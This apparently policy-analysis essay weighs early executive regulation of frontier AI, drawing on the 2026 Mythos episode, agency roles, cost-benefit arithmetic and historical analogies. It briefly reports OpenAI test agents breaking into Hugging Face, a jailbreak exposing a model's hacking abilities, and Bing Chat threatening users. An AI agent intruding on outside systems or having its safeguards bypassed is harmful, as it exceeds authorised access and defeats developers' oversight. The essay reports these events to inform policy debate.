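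Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) used METR's report to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

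Mowshowitz (2026) went much further, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put AI less than a year from fully improving itself. The urgency argument depends only on models continuing to gain dangerous abilities faster than Congress legislates, so it could hold even if that forecast is wrong.

### Where the models still fall short

Epoch AI, a research group, has published the main evidence against reading too much into such scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on those benchmarks. Epoch instead gave models its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The models had to gather context and choose tools,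 as an employee would. In October the two leading models averaged 65%.

Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy every time, averaged 65%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Fable 5.2's predecessor was among the leaders in October with 65%, so if the two rounds are comparable, models are also improving quickly at this kind of work.

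The two sets of results are compatible. An intruder either gets into a network or does not, so a model can try something, see whether it worked, and try again. Nobody can score a research plan that way. METR's estimate also covered only well-specified tasks. Epoch's findings are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace most professionals, but they are much less reassuring about hacking. They also fit the view that the pace of AI's effects depends more on institutions than on capability.

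The first premise is well supported for hacking, where models went from failing a difficult test to always passing it within a few months. Hacking tests cannot show the same for biological weapons, which the 2023 order also covered.

### Why Mythos alarmed officials

Mythos turned a general worry about AI into an immediate problem for the White House because it was good at finding unknown software flaws. Banks, hospitals and power companies often run the same programs, so one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations at once. An attacker can exploit a flaw the day they find it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it, distribute it and wait for every organisation to install it, which might take a small hospital months.

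Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, called Project Glasswing, included the makers of software that much of the internet depends on. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the administration took up its frontier AI order after Mythos appeared. Cameron (2026) wrote in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Mythos partly inspired the May 2026 draft.

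One company's caution could not contain the danger for long. By 22 May, when Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which scored almost level with Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British institute. OpenAI also restricted access, though less tightly than Anthropic. If a third developer had released a comparable model to everyone, Anthropic's restraint would have given defenders only weeks of extra time.

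Some of the possible damage would be permanent. A company cannot make stolen medical records private again, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take back the copies. But a repaired software flaw stays repaired, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. The danger from a model like Mythos may therefore be greatest in the months after it appears, while many old flaws remain open. This is a strong argument for giving defenders a temporary head start, but a weaker one for permanent controls.

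### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) in a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

In this case the intruders were a developer's own agents in a test, so rules about what customers may request would not have prevented the break-in. Such rules address the scenario people usually imagine, in which a criminal asks a chatbot for help with hacking.

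The June 2026 order offers officials a look at a model shortly before its developer gives it to trusted partners. OpenAI's agents caused harm earlier than that, while the company was still testing them, which is awkward for the order's supporters. The 2023 order's reports covered an earlier stage, but they could not have stopped the agents.

The incident is stronger evidence that developers can lose control of their systems than that the result will be a disaster. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have passed the early-warning threshold. So the second premise rests mostly on inference. The evidence makes serious harm plausible, but neither Mythos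 nor the July break-in had caused damage on the scale officials feared.

### What Congress has passed

Congress has passed laws on AI, but mostly on research and specific abuses. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, coordinated federal research and supplied the legal definition of AI that later executive orders used. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

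Neither law requires a developer to test a frontier model, report on it or delay its release. Senators held nine private forums on AI in the autumn of 2023 and published a policy roadmap in May 2024. By December 2026, more than three years after Biden signed the 2023 order, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

Members of Congress had a wide range of proposals for AI in September 2026 but little prospect of agreement, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with the power to demand evidence. Basu judged agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable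 that year, and unlikely before early 2029 whichever party controlled Congress.

The deadlock continued despite public calls for regulation from the heads of the leading AI companies. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, described their warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

But Congress can move quickly when it wants to. It passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2008 it approved a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. Both laws came after a disaster had happened or begun. Supporters of early action can fairly reply that they want to avoid waiting for a disaster, and the Patriot Act is not an encouraging model for careful legislation. The third premise is best put as a claim that Congress is unlikely to act before serious harm, which the record since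 2023 supports.

### When inaction is a decision

Opponents object that Congress also makes a choice when it declines to pass a law. The Constitution is designed to make legislation difficult. A bill must pass both chambers, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each. A president who treated every failed bill as permission to act would bypass these requirements whenever they were inconvenient.

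House Speaker Mike Johnson's position in September 2026 fits this description. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. He also argued that AI companies could slow down without a law, and proposed a summit between the president, congressional leaders and the companies. Even if this is complacent, Johnson recognized the problem and gave a reason for waiting.

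The weight of the objection depends on what Congress did. The steel seizure case of 1952 is a useful comparison. Five years before Truman's order, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants during labour disputes but left that power out of the law. Several of the justices who ruled against Truman relied on that history.

AI policy has a similar example. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that pressed states to stop enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws pursued much the same aim. Supporters of the order could not plausibly say that Congress had been too slow to consider the idea, because the Senate had already considered and rejected it.

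Congress has not rejected testing of frontier models in that way. Its members have several competing plans, none with majority support, which reveals little about what Congress as a whole wants. Existing laws also stay in force when Congress does not act. If Congress has already given an agency power to collect certain information, a president who uses that power is carrying out Congress's decision. The objection is much stronger against an order that creates a new duty and cites only the lack of a statute as its justification.

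Basu pointed out that any meaningful regulation would have to survive Trump's veto. A president cannot convincingly cite the slowness of Congress while giving it reason to expect that he will veto a bill. Trump could shorten the delay by naming a bill he would sign.

Voters do not seem to be the main obstacle. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, published a poll of Republican voters in May 2026. Kahn reported that 79% favoured government safety tests before release, and that 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute had an interest in the result, and people who support testing may disagree about who should do it. Even so, a president who ordered modest tests would probably not be going against public opinion.

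### Which agency can judge a model

The executive branch moved faster than Congress after Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, but it still took months. Trump signed the June 2026 order eight weeks after the unveiling, having called off the first signing, and officials finished the framework in early August. Well before then, OpenAI had produced a model of similar ability.

Part of the difficulty was deciding who should be in charge. Kahn, citing the *Washington Post*, described heated arguments among agencies over the draft order. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading testing through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos.

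The president's advisers also disagreed about what the review was for. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which companies need approval before selling a drug. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked the idea, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

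CAISI had the most obvious claim, since several developers already voluntarily gave it their most advanced models. But as Kahn noted, its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or to the advanced knowledge of cyber operations found elsewhere in government. CAISI might see that a model can break into a test network but not know whether a hostile state could already do the same.

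The NSA has that knowledge, so it is probably the best judge of a model's hacking ability. It also has a conflict of interest, because it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in foreign computer systems. A model that finds new flaws is a danger to American companies and a valuable tool for the agency. The NSA's expertise is also narrow, and gives no reason to think the agency could tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The 2023 order told the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

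The Treasury's strength is its relationship with the banks, an obvious target for attackers. That relationship helps it organise repairs and spread warnings, but does not qualify it to test a model. The June 2026 order gave the Treasury the clearinghouse and let the NSA decide which models are covered. Those roles match each agency's work reasonably well. The order gave CAISI no stated role, even though CAISI had the existing arrangements with developers. It also involved many other officials, and according to Cameron, six federal bodies share the work of developing just the clearinghouse.

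The fourth premise is therefore strongest when applied to defensive measures. The government can order its own agencies to repair their systems, and it can warn hospitals and utilities about flaws without first deciding how dangerous a model is. It knows much less about unreleased models. METR learned about the pace of research at Anthropic because the company gave it access, and officials relying on the voluntary framework similarly depend on companies' cooperation.

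Thirty days may well be long enough to run a test. The British institute examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and completed its twelve runs on the Zero Energy range. But the range had taken five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so the first time the institute tested them. The NSA will face the same problem with its classified benchmark, which will need harder tasks as models improve. A president can order that work, but the agency needs money from Congress to continue it.

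## Whether to act before the evidence is in

If Congress is too slow to regulate AI, the president could act first, but may know too little to do it well. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls the general problem the "dilemma of control", and it is now also known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but cannot predict its effects. Once the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

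The effects of the motor car were recognized late. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission worried about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, but hardly anyone foresaw smog, or suburbs where people could not manage without a car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that knowledge comes late because an early technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products and use it widely.

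AI fits this pattern unevenly. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it within hours, even after millions of people are using it, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. So when it becomes too late to act depends partly on how a developer releases its model.

People draw different lessons from the dilemma. Chesterman (2023) concluded that the question about a new technology is when to regulate it, not whether. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), published by the Technology Liberation Front, connects the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. Its author, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, blamed the problem partly on government becoming worse at adapting. Supporters of early executive orders make the same complaint about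 Congress, but Thierer is one of the best-known opponents of early AI regulation.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct if they turned out badly, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. By that standard, an executive order has an advantage over a statute because a president can cancel it in a day.

### Why critics call early action premature

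The objection that it is too early to act rests on three claims:

1. Nobody yet knows which of AI's possible harms will be serious.
2. Officials who write rules under that uncertainty tend to regulate the wrong thing.
3. Rules stay in force after the reasons for them have gone.

Critics who conclude that the government should wait also need a fourth claim, which they state less often, that society can tolerate or repair whatever harm occurs in the meantime.

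John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, relies mainly on the first claim. In *Cochrane's Law*, Sooran writes that Cochrane thinks governments should not regulate AI until they have experience of what it does and what it costs. In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates signed a statement urging governments and companies to prepare for an economic upheaval larger than the Industrial Revolution, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Cochrane criticised the statement and discussed it on the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, where the host, Ryan Bourne, asked whether anyone was really failing to study AI.

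Cochrane's rule works better for unemployment than for cyberattacks. Unemployment appears in monthly statistics, and Congress can increase support for workers after it rises. But a government can't gain experience of a catastrophic cyberattack without suffering one, though it already has some relevant experience from tests in which models broke into realistic networks.

The 2023 order's compute threshold gives some support to the second claim, that early rules aim at the wrong thing, because it could miss dangerous models trained with little computing power. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the focus on frontier models is too narrow. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argued that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that developers cannot do it alone. A hospital regulator, for instance, knows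 far more than the NSA about what happens when software gives a nurse the wrong dose. Howell's argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because no industry regulator oversees the criminals who carry them out.

The June 2026 order may have its own misdirected provision. It created a Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws a week after an inspector general criticised overlapping mandates and a lack of money at the existing National Vulnerability Database. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council predicted that the new body would cause confusion unless the government fixed those problems (*Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026).

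A different reason for patience is that AI's effects may arrive more slowly than its abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Like Epoch AI, they found that models still struggle with open-ended work. Expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

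If Kapoor and colleagues are right, officials have more time to respond to many of AI's effects than they might infer from the test scores. But slow organisations are a problem when the danger is hacking, because attackers can use a new model long before every hospital has patched its software. Rather than simply waiting, Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform, better evidence and much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Much of the June 2026 order's work on government networks and hospitals is resilience work, so their argument supports that part of the order better than it supports reviewing models before release.

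The third claim is that a rule can become hard to repeal after its first few years, because agencies hire staff to enforce it, companies hire staff to comply with it, and both groups may want to keep it. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments expand during crises and never shrink back to their former size. The Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026) warned of a similar progression in technology policy, from anxiety to a task force to a process, and finally to an expectation that innovators will wait for government approval. After Trump signed the June 2026 order, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute praised it for avoiding mandatory licensing but said it left "plenty of room for future regulatory overreach" (CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves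 room for overreach*).

This claim is more convincing about statutes than about executive orders. The 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months. But the habits an order creates, such as companies showing their models to officials before release, might outlast it.

### The debate over "evidence-based" policy

In September 2024, Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and sixteen colleagues published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*. They called scientific understanding of AI's risks "quite limited" and set out five priorities: understanding the risks better, making AI development more transparent, monitoring harms after release, developing defences, and reducing divisions among researchers. They also wrote that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

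California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was then deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He vetoed it, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. The newsletter Transformer reported a sudden rise in calls for evidence-based policy and said many of them implied that policy should ignore catastrophic risk for now because nobody had evidence of it.

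*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of what outsiders would need to know. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it.

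The paper also argued that the available evidence favours some conclusions over others. Researchers can measure a model's test scores more easily than its effects on society. A clean safety record may also be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The industry that would be regulated also funds much of the research. The paper compared this with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

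The paper then turned this criticism on Bommasani's group. Five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups, that the 2024 statement did not disclose. A note was later added to the statement that some contributors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know about those ties, but the ties do not make the group's argument wrong.

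The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt a labelling rule sooner, because labels reduce the ignorance.

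They listed fifteen measures of this type. Governments could set up institutes to study AI, register frontier models, and require developers to report serious incidents, assess risks and document their security. They could also protect employees who report violations. By their count, the United States had adopted only one of the fifteen as of February 2025, a government AI institute. Two more, model registration and reporting on computing power, had reached only the proposal stage under the 2023 order, which Trump had just revoked.

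Critics could object that fifteen sets of paperwork are a burden. Casper and colleagues answered that the largest developers had already promised to do the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. Critics could also object that the reports would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues replied that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

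Both answers are reasonable, but describing the harm from mistakenly including some companies in a registration rule as "practically negligible" is too confident when applied to reporting in general. A detailed report on an unreleased model would be valuable to a foreign spy. Reports are also useless unless the government employs people who can understand them, and companies may learn to write reports that satisfy officials without revealing much.

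The distinction supports the 2023 order's reporting rules, which gave the government information about large models without stopping anyone from selling them. It supports the June 2026 order less strongly. Early access produces evidence, but a developer that uses the full 30 days may have to delay giving its model to trusted partners. And because the NSA's benchmark is classified and the programme mostly informs intelligence officials, the argument that people should have access to information about AI gives the programme little support.

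The two groups were closer than the exchange suggested. In July 2025 Bommasani and many of the same colleagues urged governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect independent researchers. Like Casper's group, they warned that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what a developer may build or release.

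### The prediction of hurried rules

The law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein gave another reason not to wait in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), published five days after Trump called off the signing of the May 2026 draft. They argued that an AI model would sooner or later cause a serious cyber threat, and that a White House with no settled procedure would improvise one under intense political pressure. In their view, opponents of the draft were choosing between careful rules that people could contest now and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later, rather than between regulation and freedom.

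Frazier and Rozenshtein admitted that the draft had drawbacks. Its 90-day review would delay participating companies, and CAISI might not have enough staff to examine every model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that developers once released six models in three months. Officials could also use their influence over the choice of trusted partners to favour some companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the threat to cybersecurity justified these drawbacks. They had argued earlier that month, in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026), that leading the world in AI would require breakthroughs in testing and securing it.

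Their prediction seemed to come true within three weeks. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality, so it had to shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal (2026) described this as the first time the government had enforced export controls against an AI model already in use.

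According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could expose Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the government's account of the danger. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research company FAR.AI, told Axios the government's approach felt "very ad hoc".

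Opponents of AI regulation were just as unhappy. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) wrote that every model, like all software, will have flaws that need patching. They argued that companies will hold back new models if the government keeps using export controls without explanation. According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), they compared the threat to a sword hanging over every laboratory. The government later changed course, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described a broader move towards volatile, case-by-case control.

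The shutdown is good evidence that officials will act abruptly when a model alarms them, but weaker evidence that an early order prevents this, because Trump had signed the June 2026 order ten days before. Officials had not yet designed the voluntary framework, so supporters of early action can say the order came too late to help. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* makes much the same complaint in its title. But even a finished framework might not have prevented the shutdown. The NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do, while the dispute was over whether people could get past Anthropic's safeguards. The Commerce Department would also have kept its power over exports.

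Alarming incidents do not always lead to hurried rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Congress passed no emergency law, and the White House obtained the voluntary accord more than two months later.

Older cases suggest that a law passed after a disaster is better if someone prepared it beforehand. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress had been debating versions of the act since 1933, so it did not have to write the law in a panic. This is a reason to draft AI rules and practise using them before a crisis, even without bringing them into force.

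Higgs's theory of crises also gives opponents of regulation a reason to consider modest rules now. If governments rarely give back the powers they take in an emergency, a rule written in a calm period may be less intrusive than those powers. That reasoning works only if the early rule makes a later emergency less likely or limits how the government responds to it.

### When a precaution pays for itself

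A simple calculation with invented numbers makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a rule costs 2, in billions of dollars, and would halve a loss of 30 that occurs with probability *p*. The rule saves 15 if the loss occurs, so its expected saving is 15*p*. It pays for itself if:

**15*p* > 2, or *p* > 13%**

Now suppose that, if the loss never occurs, the unneeded rule stays in force and costs another 4. The chance of this is 1 − *p*, so the condition becomes:

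**15*p* > 2 + 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 32%**

Someone who thinks the chance of the loss is 20% should support the rule in the first case and oppose it in the second. The two sides can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to act, because one side expects the rule to stay in force after it is no longer needed.

Information from the rule can lower the bar for acting early. Developers' reports might show that the danger is smaller than officials feared. If officials then repeal an unneeded rule half the time, before it imposes any lasting cost, the expected lasting cost falls from 4 to 2. The reports might also help defenders prepare, so that the rule prevents two-thirds of the loss instead of half.

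| Assumption | The rule pays if | Minimum *p* |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting cost | 15*p* > 2 | 13% |
| An unneeded rule persists | 15*p* > 2 + 4(1 − *p*) | 32% |
| It persists, but reports lead to repeal half the time | 15*p* > 2 + 2(1 − *p*) | 24% |
| It persists, but reports help prevent two-thirds of the loss | 20*p* > 2 + 4(1 − *p*) | 25% |
| Reports have both effects | 20*p* > 2 + 2(1 − *p*) | 18% |
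| It persists, but prevents a hurried later rule that would cost 5 | 20*p* > 2 + 4(1 − *p*) | 25% |
| Repeal is easy, but a needed rule has a one-in-three chance of repeal before the loss | 10*p* > 2 | 20% |

The hurried-rule row quantifies Frazier and Rozenshtein's prediction. It assumes that the government would always impose the hurried rule after a loss and that the early rule would always prevent it. The Anthropic shutdown gives some support to the first assumption but not the second.

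Easy repeal lets a president cancel useful rules as well as useless ones. In this example, if a needed rule has more than a 58% chance of disappearing before the loss occurs, a rule that is easy to repeal is worse than one that nobody can remove. Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank, complained in its response to the June 2026 order that presidents had repeatedly built up and torn down protections for frontier AI since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen". Companies also have less reason to spend money on complying well with a rule they expect to disappear.

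The calculation does not give the true value of *p*, and its result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss is 300 instead of 30, a rule that halves it is worth adopting at a probability of just 4%, even with the lasting cost. Critics reasonably distrust such arguments, since anyone can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that nobody can give a meaningful probability for catastrophe from a future AI as capable as humans, because there are no past data to check it against. Their argument is weaker for hacking, because officials can test models and study past attacks.

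### Genetic engineering in 1976

The federal government has acted on other technologies before the evidence was in. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. Nobody had seen such an accident, but in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

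In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, issued guidelines that banned a few experiments and sorted others by suspected danger. The safest could take place in an ordinary laboratory, while the riskiest needed a sealed facility like those used for deadly viruses. For some work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its federal grants. Congress had passed no new law for this purpose, and private companies complied voluntarily.

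The NIH then looked for evidence. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt from the strict requirements.

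The early rules did hinder some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin in bacteria travelled to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, in England, because the American rules prevented it from doing the work at home. The experiment failed. A rival group working with the company Genentech succeeded that year using DNA it had made chemically, which was not subject to the strictest requirements.

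Supporters of early action can point out that the government adopted a precaution, learned from it and loosened it, while critics can point out that the feared disaster never came. The lack of an accident does not show that the guidelines prevented one, since there would also have been no accident if the experiments had been safe all along. Scientists could have tested the dangers without any rules, although the restrictions gave them a strong reason to do so quickly.

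The case counts against the claim that rules always stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. The NIH could relax its guidelines without asking Congress, and biologists who disliked them could present public evidence that they were too strict. The NSA can also revise its threshold for AI models, but its secrecy prevents that kind of public challenge.

Two differences make the example less encouraging for AI. Most of the biologists depended on federal grants, while frontier developers mostly raise money from investors and customers. The evidence on genetic engineering also became more reassuring as it accumulated, whereas the 2026 tests made the evidence on AI hacking more worrying.

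### Electronic commerce in 1997

President Bill Clinton took the opposite approach with the internet. On 1 July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, and Clinton directed federal agencies to follow it. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid unnecessary restrictions and, where they had to step in, keep the law simple and predictable. The White House preferred to let industry regulate itself on privacy but promised to reconsider if that failed. Thierer has often recommended the 1997 approach as a model for AI.

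Online shopping did grow, from less than 1% of American retail sales at the end of 1999 to about 16% in 2024, and American companies came to dominate much of the internet. But this success was not due to the framework alone. In Britain, which had stricter privacy law, online shopping reached about a quarter of retail sales. Congress had also passed a statute in 1996 that gave websites broad protection from lawsuits over what their users posted, which a president could not have done through a policy paper.

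Privacy went less well. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission found that more than 85% of the websites it surveyed collected personal information, but only 14% of the commercial sites told visitors anything about how they used it. Congress quickly passed a law protecting children's data. In 2000 a narrow majority of the commission concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a general privacy law, which Congress had still not passed a quarter of a century later. By then some of the world's largest companies made their money by using personal data to sell advertising, as Collingridge would have predicted.

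Even so, the officials of 1997 might not have written good rules. They could not have foreseen smartphones or social media, and their record on encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, is not encouraging. At the time, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption to keep it from foreign adversaries, so software companies built weakened versions for customers abroad. The government dropped most of these restrictions in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use the weakened encryption.

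The internet example therefore supports both the critics' fear of badly aimed rules and the fear of waiting too long. Leaving online shops alone was fairly safe, because a customer whose parcel never arrived knew about it and could complain. Few people could see what companies did with their data, so complaints came slowly. A serious AI-assisted cyberattack might be obvious at once, but a new rule would then come too late to help its victims.

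The White House's 1997 promise to reconsider privacy had no deadline, no measure of failure and no official responsible for acting on it. The NIH, by contrast, had a committee that regularly reviewed its guidelines and recommended changes. A president who wanted to wait on AI could improve on the 1997 promise by announcing which test results or incidents would lead to new rules, and one who wanted to act early could announce which results would end the rules.

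## The cost of delay and competition with China

Testing a model before release takes time, and a country with a narrow lead over a rival may not want to take that time. Trump gave this reason when he called off the signing of the May 2026 draft. Twelve days later he signed almost the same text with a shorter review.

### The cancelled signing

The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross, began consulting AI companies on a response to Claude Mythos at the end of April. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording, according to *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), a TechCentral.ie article summarising Politico's reporting.

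Gizmodo published a leaked draft of the order in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft had the same voluntary framework as the order Trump signed in June, except that it allowed the government up to 90 days of early access. It already included the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing.

Kahn reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated they favoured the plan. Others in the industry wanted a lighter version. In the Politico article *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) wrote that industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14.

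The main opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had taken part in a review of the draft that week, and White House officials thought he supported it. On the evening of 20 May he began raising objections, and the next morning he phoned Trump without telling the staff. He argued that companies were already cooperating, and that federal review would slow them down and help China. He also feared that a later administration would make the voluntary programme compulsory. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

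Accounts differ on the role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor wrote that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk called this false, writing that he still did not know what the order contained and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation also came after that decision, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because a senior White House official and two other people described his intervention to Politico.

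"We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters that day, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He also mentioned the jobs AI was creating and said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Other explanations for the postponement were that Trump "just hates regulation", as one person told Axios, and that several chief executives had been unable to attend at short notice.

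### From 90 days to 30

Trump discussed the order again with Sacks and White House staff on 1 June and signed it the next day. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit and an understanding that the order would apply only to advanced models. Others in the discussions had wanted to make testing mandatory.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists only two notable differences between the two texts: the shorter window and a formal role for the Secretary of Commerce in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delaying the order but "lost the war".

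That verdict may undervalue what Sacks won. He said afterwards that a 30-day window would let developers take part without delaying their releases. If he is right, the objection about China was a good reason to reject the May draft but not the June order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted the change as a probable compromise between officials worried about security and those worried about losing ground to China.

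### Divisions among Trump's supporters

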